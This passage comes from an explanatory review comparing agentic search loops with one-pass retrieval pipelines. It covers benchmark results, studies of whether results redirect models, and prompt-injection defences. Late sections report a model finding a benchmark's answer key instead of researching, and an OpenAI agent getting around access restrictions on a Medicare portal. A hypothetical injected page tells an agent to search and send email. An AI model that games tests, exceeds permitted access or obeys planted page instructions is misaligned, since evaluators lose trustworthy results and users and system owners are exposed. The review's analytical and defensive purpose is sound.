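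Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining a reranker with a loop, and McCleary and Ghawaly's results support this. Their loops began with BM25. Adding dense retrieval raised accuracy on HotpotQA by an average of 6.36 points across six models, and adding a reranker as well brought the gain to 9.29. Both improvements to retrieval helped more than planning first, which added 5.69 points.

Ferrazzi and colleagues also compared final answers on FiQA, using four sizes of the Qwen3 model and having another language model judge the answers. With the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, the loop gave acceptable answers to 58.4% of questions and the pipeline to 51.4%. With 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the pipeline was ahead by 3.6, 2.7 and 3.7 points. They report that the loop used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long.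 In their detailed figures, the ratio for input tokens averages 2.7 on FiQA and 3.6 on the grammar forum.

### Questions with several hops

The theory predicts a larger gain when one page names the next thing to look up. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A-RAG* on three multi-hop collections, using an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-5-mini. Their simple loop had one tool, a dense retriever that returned whole chunks of about 1,000 tokens. Their full loop had a keyword search and a dense search that returned only the matching sentences, and a third tool for reading a full chunk.

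They also ran two single-pass systems, HippoRAG2 and LinearRAG, which build a network of names and facts across the documents before receiving a question. The search follows links in this network, so it can reach a second page that does not resemble the question. Each pair of accuracy figures below gives GPT-4o-mini first and GPT-5-mini second.

| System | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Tokens retrieved per MuSiQue question |
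|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.3% / 35.8% | 45.4% / 63.6% | 30.3% / 51.3% | 0 |
| One dense search | 38.6% / 52.8% | 74.5% / 81.2% | 42.6% / 50.2% | 5,387 |
| HippoRAG2 | 40.6% / 61.7% | 80.7% / 84.8% | 64.7% / 82.0% | 5,411 |
| LinearRAG | 34.8% / 62.4% | 72.0% / 86.2% | 62.9% / 87.2% | 5,418 |
| Simple loop | 43.8% / 66.2% | 76.6% / 90.8% | 52.3% / 70.6% | 56,360 |
| Full loop | 46.1% / 74.1% | 77.1% / 94.5% | 60.2% / 89.7% | 5,663 |

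With GPT-5-mini, the full loop beat a single search by 21.3 points on MuSiQue, 13.3 on HotpotQA and 39.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where a single search was no better than answering from memory. The gains were much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, at 7.5, 2.6 and 17.6 points. Raising the limit from five steps to 20 also helped GPT-5-mini about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may therefore benefit more from a loop than these figures suggest, although they can also answer more questions without searching.

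With GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG2 was more accurate than the full loop on two of the three collections. With GPT-5-mini, LinearRAG came within 2.5 points of the full loop on 2WikiMultihopQA and was far ahead of the simple loop. A fixed search over linked documents can apparently find much of what a second hop would find, just as a fixed list of better questions can identify one of 1,024 items. But on MuSiQue with GPT-5-mini, the full loop was nearly 12 points ahead of both networks.

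Compared with a single search, the simple loop retrieved five to ten times as much text, while the full loop retrieved about the same amount on MuSiQue and roughly half as much on the other two collections. The full loop retrieved less than the simple loop because the model could look at a few sentences before deciding what to read. These counts exclude the model's reasoning and the repeated processing of the growing context at every step, so the full loop used more computation than they suggest.

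Du and colleagues then read 100 wrong answers from each of several runs. When GPT-4o-mini searched once on MuSiQue, 36% of its failures came from not finding a page that was in the collection, and 35% came from misunderstanding text that contained the answer. When GPT-5-mini used the loop on the same collection, 82% of its failures were errors in a chain of reasoning. In 40% of those, the model had read a chunk that contained the answer but confused it with something else. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a loop mainly helps a model find the evidence.

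### How many searches are enough?

McCleary and Ghawaly varied how many searches the model in a loop was allowed to make. The averages below weight their six models equally.

| Searches allowed | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 56.1% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 71.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 75.1% | 28.5% |
| No fixed limit | 76.6% | 74.9% | 34.4% |

The second search helped most on HotpotQA, where most questions need two pages. McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that gains level off after about three searches. That is true of HotpotQA, but accuracy on the other two collections rose by another 4.5 and 5.9 points when they removed the limit on searches.

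The rise on TriviaQA is surprising, because its questions often need only one fact from one document. Gemma 3 27B rose from 32.9% with one search to 74.6% with unlimited searches, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at about 86% throughout. For the weaker models, the later searches probably corrected for a bad first query rather than adding a second hop. A better rewriter or retriever might have achieved the same in one search.

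A model limited to one search in a loop also differs from a pipeline because it has to manage its own budget. McCleary and Ghawaly found that models allowed only one search tended to write long responses that used up their tokens. They note that they did not test an ordinary single-search pipeline. The table therefore measures the value of further searches within a loop, and probably overstates a loop's advantage over a pipeline.

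### The same questions in a growing collection

Most test collections have a fixed size, but a company's files keep growing. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same 500 questions on 28 collections of a fictional company's files, ranging from 1,144 documents (1.7 million tokens) to 511,959 documents (601 million tokens). Each larger collection contained all the smaller ones. Every collection included the relevant documents and a set of misleading ones, so only the amount of background material changed. Some of the team had also worked on *A-RAG*, so they were unlikely to be biased against loops.

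One system made a single BM25 search and passed the top five chunks to the model, Qwen3.6-27B. In the other, the same model explored the files in a loop of up to 80 model calls. It could list a folder, find up to 30 files containing an exact phrase, or read the first 8,000 characters of a file. The scores, out of 100, combine the correctness and completeness of the answers.

| Documents | One BM25 search | Loop with file commands |
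|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 |

The loop and BM25 were about equal at 10 million tokens, and BM25 was ahead in every larger collection. Even in the smallest collection, the loop used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for BM25. In the largest, the loop ran out of calls on 31% of the questions. A single dense search scored 29.9 there, no better than the loop.

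The paper's title makes this look like a defeat for loops, but Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the search tool. On a sample of 150 questions, they kept the same model and the same limit on calls but replaced the file commands with BM25 search and a tool for reading the documents it found. The results for the full collection were:

| System | Score | Model calls per question | Tokens per question |
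|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 54.8 | 1 | 5,800 |
| Loop with file commands | 36.9 | 36.1 | 895,000 |
| Loop with BM25 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 101,000 |

This comparison isolates the value of seeing a result more cleanly than the others from 2026. The harness forced the loop's first search to use the original question, and the team checked that it returned the same five chunks as the single search. Both systems therefore started from the same evidence, and the loop's lead of 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 20.1) comes from what happened after that first search.

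Better queries probably account for only part of that lead. The share of questions for which the system found at least one relevant document rose from 71.6% to 78.0%. Much of the rest may have come from reading more of a document that the first search had already found, which the single search could not do. Wang and colleagues did not test a single search that returned as much text as the loop read. When they doubled the number of BM25 chunks from five to ten in two small collections, the scores hardly changed, but the effect could be larger in a collection of half a million documents.

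The details of a loop can matter as much as the choice between a loop and a pipeline. On the smallest collection, Wang and colleagues ran the same model on the same files in three harnesses. Their own harness scored 86.3, Pi-Agent scored 82.3, and OpenAI's Codex scored 43.9. A single BM25 search scored 82.1.

### Which questions justify a loop

Wang and colleagues broke down their results on the 42,587-document collection by question type. The file loop did best on questions that needed a complete answer, scoring 56 against BM25's 27, presumably because five chunks often cannot hold everything on a subject. It also led on questions about projects, questions that depended on details within one document, and questions where documents contradicted each other. BM25 was as good or better on basic look-ups and four other types.

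Questions of one of those types had no answer in the collection. After a single search that found nothing useful, the model usually said it could not answer. In the loop, it sometimes kept searching until it found something it treated as an answer. More searching gives a model more chances to find the right document, but also to find a plausible wrong one.

The wording of the questions also matters. Workplace questions often contain exact names that BM25 can match. When the team paraphrased the questions in the smallest collection, BM25 scored 63.9 and the file loop 73.3, a wider gap than with the original wording. In a loop, the model can try another word after a search fails, which is impossible with a single search.

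For a question that needs one fact and contains recognizable names, a pipeline with a good retriever and reranker is usually as accurate as a loop and several times cheaper. A loop is most likely to be worth its cost when the first page mentions the next thing to look up, when the answer has to cover many documents, or when the documents disagree. The loop needs a strong model and a search tool that ranks the whole collection. With a weaker model, a single search over linked documents may do just as well on multi-hop questions. If a question has several independent parts, a system can run a fixed batch of searches in parallel.

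Running the loop on every question in the largest collection that Wang and colleagues tested took about 95,000 more tokens per question than a single search and raised the score by 14.6 points. That is roughly 650,000 extra tokens for each additional answer with a full score. A router could reduce this by sending only the harder questions to the loop, but the one in *Adaptive-RAG* had to judge difficulty from the question's wording and was often wrong. In the loop with BM25, the prompt told the model to read the first five chunks and answer immediately if they were sufficient. It is better to decide then, because the model can see whether the first search worked before starting a longer one.

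## Does the model change course because of what it finds?

A search loop lets the model replan after every result, but the results may not change what it does next. A model could guess the answer from the question alone, run four searches about that guess and then submit it. The trajectory would look like research even if the model would have written the same queries after reading very different pages.

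The loop's policy gives a way to state the difference. Let c be the context up to a search, r the result that came back and r′ some other result that might have come back. The results redirect the model to the extent that

$$\pi(a \mid c, r) \neq \pi(a \mid c, r')$$

where a is the next action. Almost any change in the context shifts these probabilities a little. What matters is how large the shift is, and whether it takes the search somewhere better. The number of searches does not settle this. In the test by Ferrazzi and colleagues the model searched again only 10% of the time, but a model that searches 20 times may not be responding to its results either.

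### How to test for influence

One method is to trace where a query's content came from. If the name Front Row first appears in a retrieved article and then in the next query, it probably came from the article. Tracing works on existing records, but it cannot rule out that the name came from the model's training data.

Changing the search results gives stronger evidence. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a language model rewrites the agent's search results during the run to assert a wrong value chosen beforehand. Unrelated results stay unchanged, and repeating a query returns the same edited text. If the agent then answers with the planted value, it almost certainly got that value from the results.

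An experimenter can also compare the model with a copy that does not get the latest result. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) does this for 10,000 pairs of search states. Both states in a pair have the same history, reasoning and query, but one lacks the passages the query has just returned. The model draws a conclusion from each state, and a judge scores the conclusions. If the scores are equal, the search gave the model nothing it needed at that step.

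### Guessing first, searching afterwards

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) combines query tracing with two other tests of recent models, in which the models work without tools or without the documents that support the answer. It starts from BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions describe something obscure through a series of clues. In one, the model must name a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

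Six models first answered without tools. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right, which somewhat favors guessing. The average across the six models and four test collections was 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. Their final scores were about three points apart, although much more of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score came from using tools.

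The second test used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, in which people have marked the ones that support each answer. The experimenters removed these supporting documents from the index. The models could search as usual, but found only documents that were irrelevant or that looked relevant but didn't help.

| Questions solved in at least one of four attempts | No search | Search, with supporting documents removed |
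|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models mainly use search to confirm what they already believe, and that the search loop fails when they don't find confirmation. But the 20-point drop is good evidence that the search results affected the models' answers, leading them away from correct ones they could have given. A model that ignored its results would have scored about the same in both columns.

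Some of the drop may also come from the instructions. The prompt for answering without tools told the models to commit to their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed the search prompt might decline to give an answer it could not support, and the scores do not distinguish such a refusal from a wrong answer. However, the harness required a final answer from any run that reached its step or context limit.

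The third test traced where each query's key information first appeared. A query counted as model-originated if the information came first from the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it came first from a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds, when the models had more results to draw on. After a failed search, the models often just reworded the query.

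The models also made little visible use of good results. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds in 32.2% of cases for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

Both measures may understate how much the results influence the model. If a model reads two pages and infers a name that neither contains, the name first appears in its reasoning, so the next query counts as the model's own. A supporting document may also repeat something the model read earlier, so the model has no reason to mention it again. Still, such repetition would not easily account for two-thirds of the supporting evidence.

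### Questions too new to guess

The same study built a new test, also called LiveBrowseComp, to find out how the models do when they cannot guess. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or a little-known film. Three people tried each question, and it stayed in the test only if none of them solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

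The table gives the average share of correct answers over four attempts, with search.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
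| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the individual scores in the paper show drops of 13.8 to 35.8. MiniMax M2.5, the best guesser on BrowseComp, came last. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score but overtook five models.

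The new questions might be harder, so the experimenters had a separate group of people attempt questions from both tests using web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This makes it less likely that the new questions are harder, although recent and obscure pages could still be harder to find through the one search service the models used.

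The new scores are also evidence against the strongest reading of the earlier tests, that models can only confirm guesses. Models correctly answered 28% to 43% of the questions they could not guess, and nearly all of those answers must have depended on what they found. Many runs on BrowseComp ended after very few rounds, as if the model had checked a guess and stopped, but such short runs were much less common on the new questions. Models apparently check a guess when they can make one from memory, but they can often find the answer by searching when they can't.

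### New words in 14 million searches

Evidence from outside the laboratory seems to show that models do change course because of what they find. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside programs had sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions and found that, on average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier results.

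They call this measure the context-driven term adoption rate, or CTAR. For the step from query q_k to query q_{k+1}, it is

$$\mathrm{CTAR}_k = \frac{|N_k \cap C_k|}{|N_k|}, \qquad N_k = \mathrm{Terms}(q_{k+1}) \setminus \mathrm{Terms}(q_k)$$

Here Terms(q) is the set of different words in a query, leaving out very common ones such as "the". N_k contains the words in the new query that were not in the one just before it, and C_k contains every word in the results so far. Suppose a model searches for "Apple Remote" and then for "Front Row software keyboard". The second query has four new words. If the first results contain "front" and "row" but not "software" or "keyboard", the CTAR is 2/4, or 50%.

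Ning and colleagues had a language model sort the steps by how the query changed:

| Change from one query to the next | Share of steps | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 21.76% | 78.35% |
| Broader | 9.02% | 52.95% |
| Another side of the same topic | 37.07% | 69.59% |
| The same or nearly the same | 32.15% | 20.92% |
| All steps | 100% | 54.35% |

A step with no new words scores zero, so repeated queries lower the average. Without such steps, the average is about 70%. But nearly a third of all steps changed almost nothing, and in fact-finding sessions this share rose to 42.68% by the ninth step. Tian and colleagues found a similar sign of stalling in Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, where the predicted quality of the search results fell in later rounds, though this could also be because harder questions take more rounds.

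Ning and colleagues acknowledge that shared words do not prove influence. Search results are about the same subject as the query, so they contain many of the words anyone would use next. A model that learned about Front Row in training might have searched for it whatever the results contained. To interpret the 54%, you would need to know how many of the new words would have appeared in the results anyway. One way to estimate this is to check the words against results for a different question on the same subject. The logs also leave out what happened on the user's side. The team had to rerun the queries to recover the results, and could not tell which results the program had given to a model.

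The measure can also miss influence. If a model reads that a film came out in France and then searches in French, its query may share no words with the page that prompted the change. A search that returns nothing useful can also lead the model to try a different approach without supplying any words for the next query.

### How far the two findings conflict

In the same search, more than half of the queries can come from the model while more than half of the new words appear in the results. Suppose a model reads the Apple Remote question and wrongly guesses that the program is iTunes. It searches for "Apple Remote", gets results that happen to mention iTunes, and then searches for "iTunes keyboard". By the rule in *LiveBrowseComp*, this last query is model-originated because the guess came before the results. In the log study, "iTunes" counts as a word found in the results.

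The log study also counts a word as new if it was missing from the previous query, even if the user's question contained it. A model that works through the clues in a long question, one query at a time, can therefore get a high CTAR without using anything from its search results. The logs contain only the queries, so there is no way to exclude words that came from the question.

The agents and tasks differ too. *LiveBrowseComp* traced known models on questions chosen for their difficulty. The logs come from unknown programs, some of which may have been designer-written loops, and in 89% of the labeled sessions the task was to find facts. On easier questions, a model has less need to guess and more chance to pick up the next name from a page. The findings do not conflict, because the 54% measured by CTAR is not the share of searches that the results directed.

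### Changing what the model reads

Experiments that change what the model has read can get closer to an answer. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a ReAct-style loop on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and at most four searches per question. They deleted each document the model had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They compared each replay with the original run on answer quality, number of searches, and how well the next query found the documents needed for the question.

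One question asks for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills against global warming. The first search returned a passage that names Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but does not mention her party. A model given only that passage could not answer. In the loop, the next query used her name and found the party.

Most deletions did much less, and the median effect on all three measures was zero. On a combined score, about 37% of the 23,322 deletions made the run worse, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that around a third of the documents mattered to the search although they looked useless by themselves. But answers were on average slightly better after a deletion, by 0.02 on an F₁ scale from 0 to 1, so other deletions must have helped. The team also doesn't report replaying any runs without a deletion. A model can vary a little between runs even on its most predictable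 settings, so some of the 37% may be due to that variation.

In the same study, names concentrated in the relevant documents reached the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. The model was therefore more likely to reuse the useful names, although it might have searched for some of them even without seeing them in the documents.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) made the test harder by taking a wrong answer that a model had given without searching and putting it back into the conversation as the model's earlier reply. In one experiment, the model could not search but received passages containing the correct answer. Adding "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer lowered the accuracy of Nemotron, an open-weight model, by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy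 fell by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 12.6.

In a second experiment, with 25 or 26 questions per model, the models could search. Pagadala and colleagues placed the page with the answer first in the results, but the models often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. Evidence in the context can clearly change these models' answers, but in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its context from the start, Nemotron still used up its searches and gave no answer.

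Better search results alone may therefore do little to improve accuracy. In another comparison, when the search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents it found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

Models also differ in whether they react to bad results. *DeepStress* (2026) gave agents documents of declining quality. Agents using GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially when set to reason at length. Most of the specialized open-weight agents made few searches and hardly changed, although Search-R1 was an exception on HotpotQA when none of the documents were relevant.

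Results can also redirect a model too much. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave agents accurate evidence about a question similar to the one they had to answer, and they tended to give the similar question's answer instead. In the Apple Remote case, an agent making this mistake would read a correct page about what controls Apple TV and answer from that.

### What the written thoughts contribute

A trajectory usually includes a reason for each change of course, such as "There is no such article, so try the one about the software." Yao and colleagues claimed that thoughts like this help a model form, track and update its plans. If so, the thoughts would be useful evidence of how results redirect a search.

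Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the claim on ALFWorld, the game of household tasks. They changed the thoughts in the prompt's two worked examples. One version moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. Another replaced them with a stock prompting phrase unrelated to the task. A third removed the guidance and added failed actions.

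| Tasks completed | Original ReAct | Thoughts all at the start | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 53.3% |

The three GPT models did better with the thoughts at the start, and the placebo lowered their performance little, if at all. The similarity of the examples to the task mattered far more. When both examples showed a different kind of household task, no model completed more than 6.6% of the tasks. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples.

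Claude Opus, the strongest model in the test, does not fit this conclusion well. Its score fell from 56.6% to 30% with placebo thoughts, although it attempted only 60 tasks. The experiment changed the thoughts in the prompt, but the model still saw the outcome of each of its actions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether outcomes make a model change course, and more about whether the model needs written thoughts to do so. The tested models date from 2023 and early 2024 and were copying examples in a game. Many later search models, such as Search-R1, learned through training to reason between searches. In search loops, the written reviews that McCleary and Ghawaly tested helped one model and hurt another.

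A model's written reason for a step is weak evidence of what caused that step. In the Apple Remote example, PaLM made the same corrected search with and without written thoughts.

### Testing a guess or confirming it

A good reply to the finding about model-originated queries is that experts also search from a hypothesis. A doctor who suspects a disease orders the test that would confirm it or rule it out, without first reading the whole medical literature. Starting from a guess can save many searches, and the share of queries that begin with one does not measure how well the model searches.

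What matters is whether the search could have counted against the guess. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If H is the guess and r is the result,

$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(\neg H \mid r)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the result is if the guess is right with how likely it is if the guess is wrong. If the two are about equal, the result is little evidence for or against the guess.

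Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to the Siri Remote as the other device that controls Front Row. It could search for "Siri Remote Front Row". A retriever returns its best matches whether or not the guess is right, so pages that mention both names might come back 90% of the time if it is right and 80% if it is wrong. Finding them should raise the probability only to 43%. The model could instead search for "ways to control Front Row". The list it finds might include the Siri Remote 80% of the time if the guess is right and 5% if it is wrong. The probability would then rise to 91% if the device is on the list and fall to 12% if it is not. Although the model starts from the same guess, the second search can also return a different answer, such as the keyboard.

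By the same rule, some of the fall in the test with missing documents was reasonable. The models had no sign that someone had removed the evidence. When a search that should have found support finds none, a careful searcher becomes less confident, even in a correct guess. It would then report that it had found nothing rather than pick a different answer from the misleading documents that remained.

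A model that tests hypotheses well also keeps more than one open. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) warns that if a model first chooses the wrong hypothesis, further searches may only make it more confident in that choice. The paper's method, HypoSearch, has the model consider several hypotheses before it commits its searches to one.

The experiments by Pagadala and colleagues come closest to measuring whether models give up a bad guess. When four models were shown their own wrong answer, stated confidently, with passages that were on the subject but gave no useful evidence, 81.8% of their definite answers repeated it. The share fell to 53.2% when the passages contained part of the evidence but not the answer. A full test would also need to pair correct guesses with misleading passages, because a model that dropped every guess as soon as a passage contradicted it would do well in this experiment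 and badly in the one on neighboring questions.

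## What else can steer a loop: unplanned routes and the pages it reads

The error message that gave ReAct the right title for Front Row came from outside the system and changed the system's next step. Anything else a search returns can do the same, including text written to steer the model. Repeated failures can also lead the model to take a route its designer never considered.

### What retrieved text can change

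Take only the searches and other tool calls, and leave aside internal parts such as rerankers. Each call at step t has a tool u_t and an input v_t, such as a query. Let q be the question and r_{<t} the results of all earlier calls. Three designs then differ as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one-pass pipeline:} \quad & (u_t, v_t) = g_t(q) \\
\text{up-front plan:} \quad & u_t = g_t(q), \quad v_t = k_t(q, r_{<t}) \\
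\text{search loop:} \quad & (u_t, v_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, r_{<t})
\end{aligned}$$

Only the first line lacks r. In the second, results can change a call's input but not which calls the system makes, and in the third they can change both. In all three lines, the answer depends on the results.

| Design | Can a page change the answer? | Can it change the next query? | Can it change which step comes next? |
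|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass pipeline | Yes | No | No |
| Up-front plan, as in ReWOO | Yes | Yes, through placeholders | No |
| Designer-written loop, as in IRCoT | Yes | Yes, through the model's last sentence | Only by ending the rounds sooner or later |
| Search loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A designer can list every kind of step a pipeline will take before anyone uses it. A loop with three tools and ten steps allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of tool calls, and the input to each call can be almost any text, so nobody can check every possibility in advance. A loop's designer can only decide which tools to offer and what limits to put on them.

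### A search that ended at the answer key

The clearest published example comes from the BrowseComp test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores for two set-ups. In one, a single model searched the web. In the other, a lead model could only start subagents, which searched, opened pages and ran code.

In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the second set-up had obtained the official answers to two questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model began with ordinary research. In one case it processed about 30 million tokens across dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it wrote that such an oddly specific question might come from a test for AI systems, and it also considered that the question might have no answer. It then went through known tests by name, ruling one out after checking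 122 of its questions, until it identified BrowseComp and found the answers online. It confirmed one answer with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

After repeated failures, the model switched to a different kind of search, whereas the models in *LiveBrowseComp* often just reworded a failed query. The idea seems to have come from the wording of the question and from what the model had learned in training about tests. As far as the published account shows, no page had suggested it.

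Anthropic had not told the model to avoid such a route, so it does not class the behavior as a security problem, The Decoder reports. The company did raise a concern about how far a model might go to complete a long, difficult task. An answer taken from the key scores the same as one found by research, so a reward for correct final answers would not distinguish between them.

A better detection method led Anthropic to correct both scores:

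| | Lead model with subagents | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an unintended solution | 11 | 3 |
| Share of 1,266 questions | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| Score before correction | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Score after correction | 86.57% | 83.73% |
| Method of correction | Ran the 11 again with the leaks removed, and 8 were still correct | Marked all 3 as wrong |

The 11 include the two questions described above. In the other nine, the model had probably just come across leaked answers on the web. The Decoder gives 0.87% and 0.24% as the rates of the more elaborate behavior, but 0.87% matches all 11 unintended solutions and 0.24% matches all three. Subagents run more searches, so they have more chances to find a leak, but the counts are small. If both set-ups were equally prone to the problem, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6% of the time.

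The effect on the scores was tiny, but the model tried this route on 18 questions, or 1.4% of the test. It succeeded on two and failed on the other 16, for example because a site required a login. In four cases the model searched for the test instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer.

flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a blog post, calls Anthropic's account disinformation. Its argument is that the answers were disguised rather than protected, because anyone could get what they needed to read them. Real barriers, such as logins, did stop the model. This is a fair objection to headlines about cracked encryption, and it lowers the estimate of the skill involved. It doesn't explain away the earlier part of the episode, in which a system with a factual question to answer began to investigate where the question came from. The blogger also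 found one part of the episode interesting, namely that the model got past an obstacle by finding another copy of the file.

### Searches that leave something behind

Nakano and colleagues judged WebGPT's risk to be very low partly because the model could only send queries and follow links. But on today's web, sending a query can also add content. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post, highlights another finding in Anthropic's account, that some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into lasting pages that search engines can index. An agent that searches one of these sites publishes a fragment of its own search, and a later agent with the same question may find it. The post compares this to ants coordinating through scent trails, and leaves to future work whether agents could use such traces in the same way.

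A pipeline's queries can reveal the user's question, and a loop's queries can also reveal things it has read. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MosaicLeaks, a test with 1,001 tasks that combined a company's private documents with the public web. Another model that saw only the agents' queries could infer answers to private questions and claims from the documents. Agents that did better at the tasks tended to put more context into their queries and so leaked more.

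Agents have also taken unplanned routes into live systems. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said its models had been looking for information and statistics about the country during an internal evaluation and took actions the company had not planned, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*. The Australian prime minister said the agent got around access restrictions while collecting figures on health spending, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. Neither report includes what the agent had read just before it left the permitted route, so it is unclear whether failed searches played the same part as in the BrowseComp case.

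### Instructions planted in a page

Prompt injection, unlike the BrowseComp case, is a deliberate attempt to steer the model. An attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or other content, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains.

The attack works because the harness joins the designer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages into one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark each part, but the labels are also tokens. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, traces the weakness to this shared sequence, in which the model has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data.

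Suppose a page about Front Row includes an instruction for AI models to look up a certain shop's remote control and recommend it. In a one-pass pipeline, the answering model might add the recommendation to its answer, but no further search would run. In a loop, the model might also search for the shop and read its page, which could contain more instructions. If the harness offered a tool for sending email, the page could include instructions to use that too. The harness would have no obvious basis for blocking these calls, since they would have the same format as any others.

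### Fixing the plan before reading anything

One defense is to have the model choose all its steps before it sees any outside text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so they restrict what the agent can do.

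In the "plan-then-execute" pattern, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, the model first writes a plan with two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, because the plan is already complete. ReWOO has the same structure, although Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to save tokens.

The protection is incomplete because results can still affect the inputs to later calls, as the second line of the formulas shows. In the calendar example, the planted text could change the body of the email in any way, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. A plan that only finds and moves files could still move private ones to a public folder.

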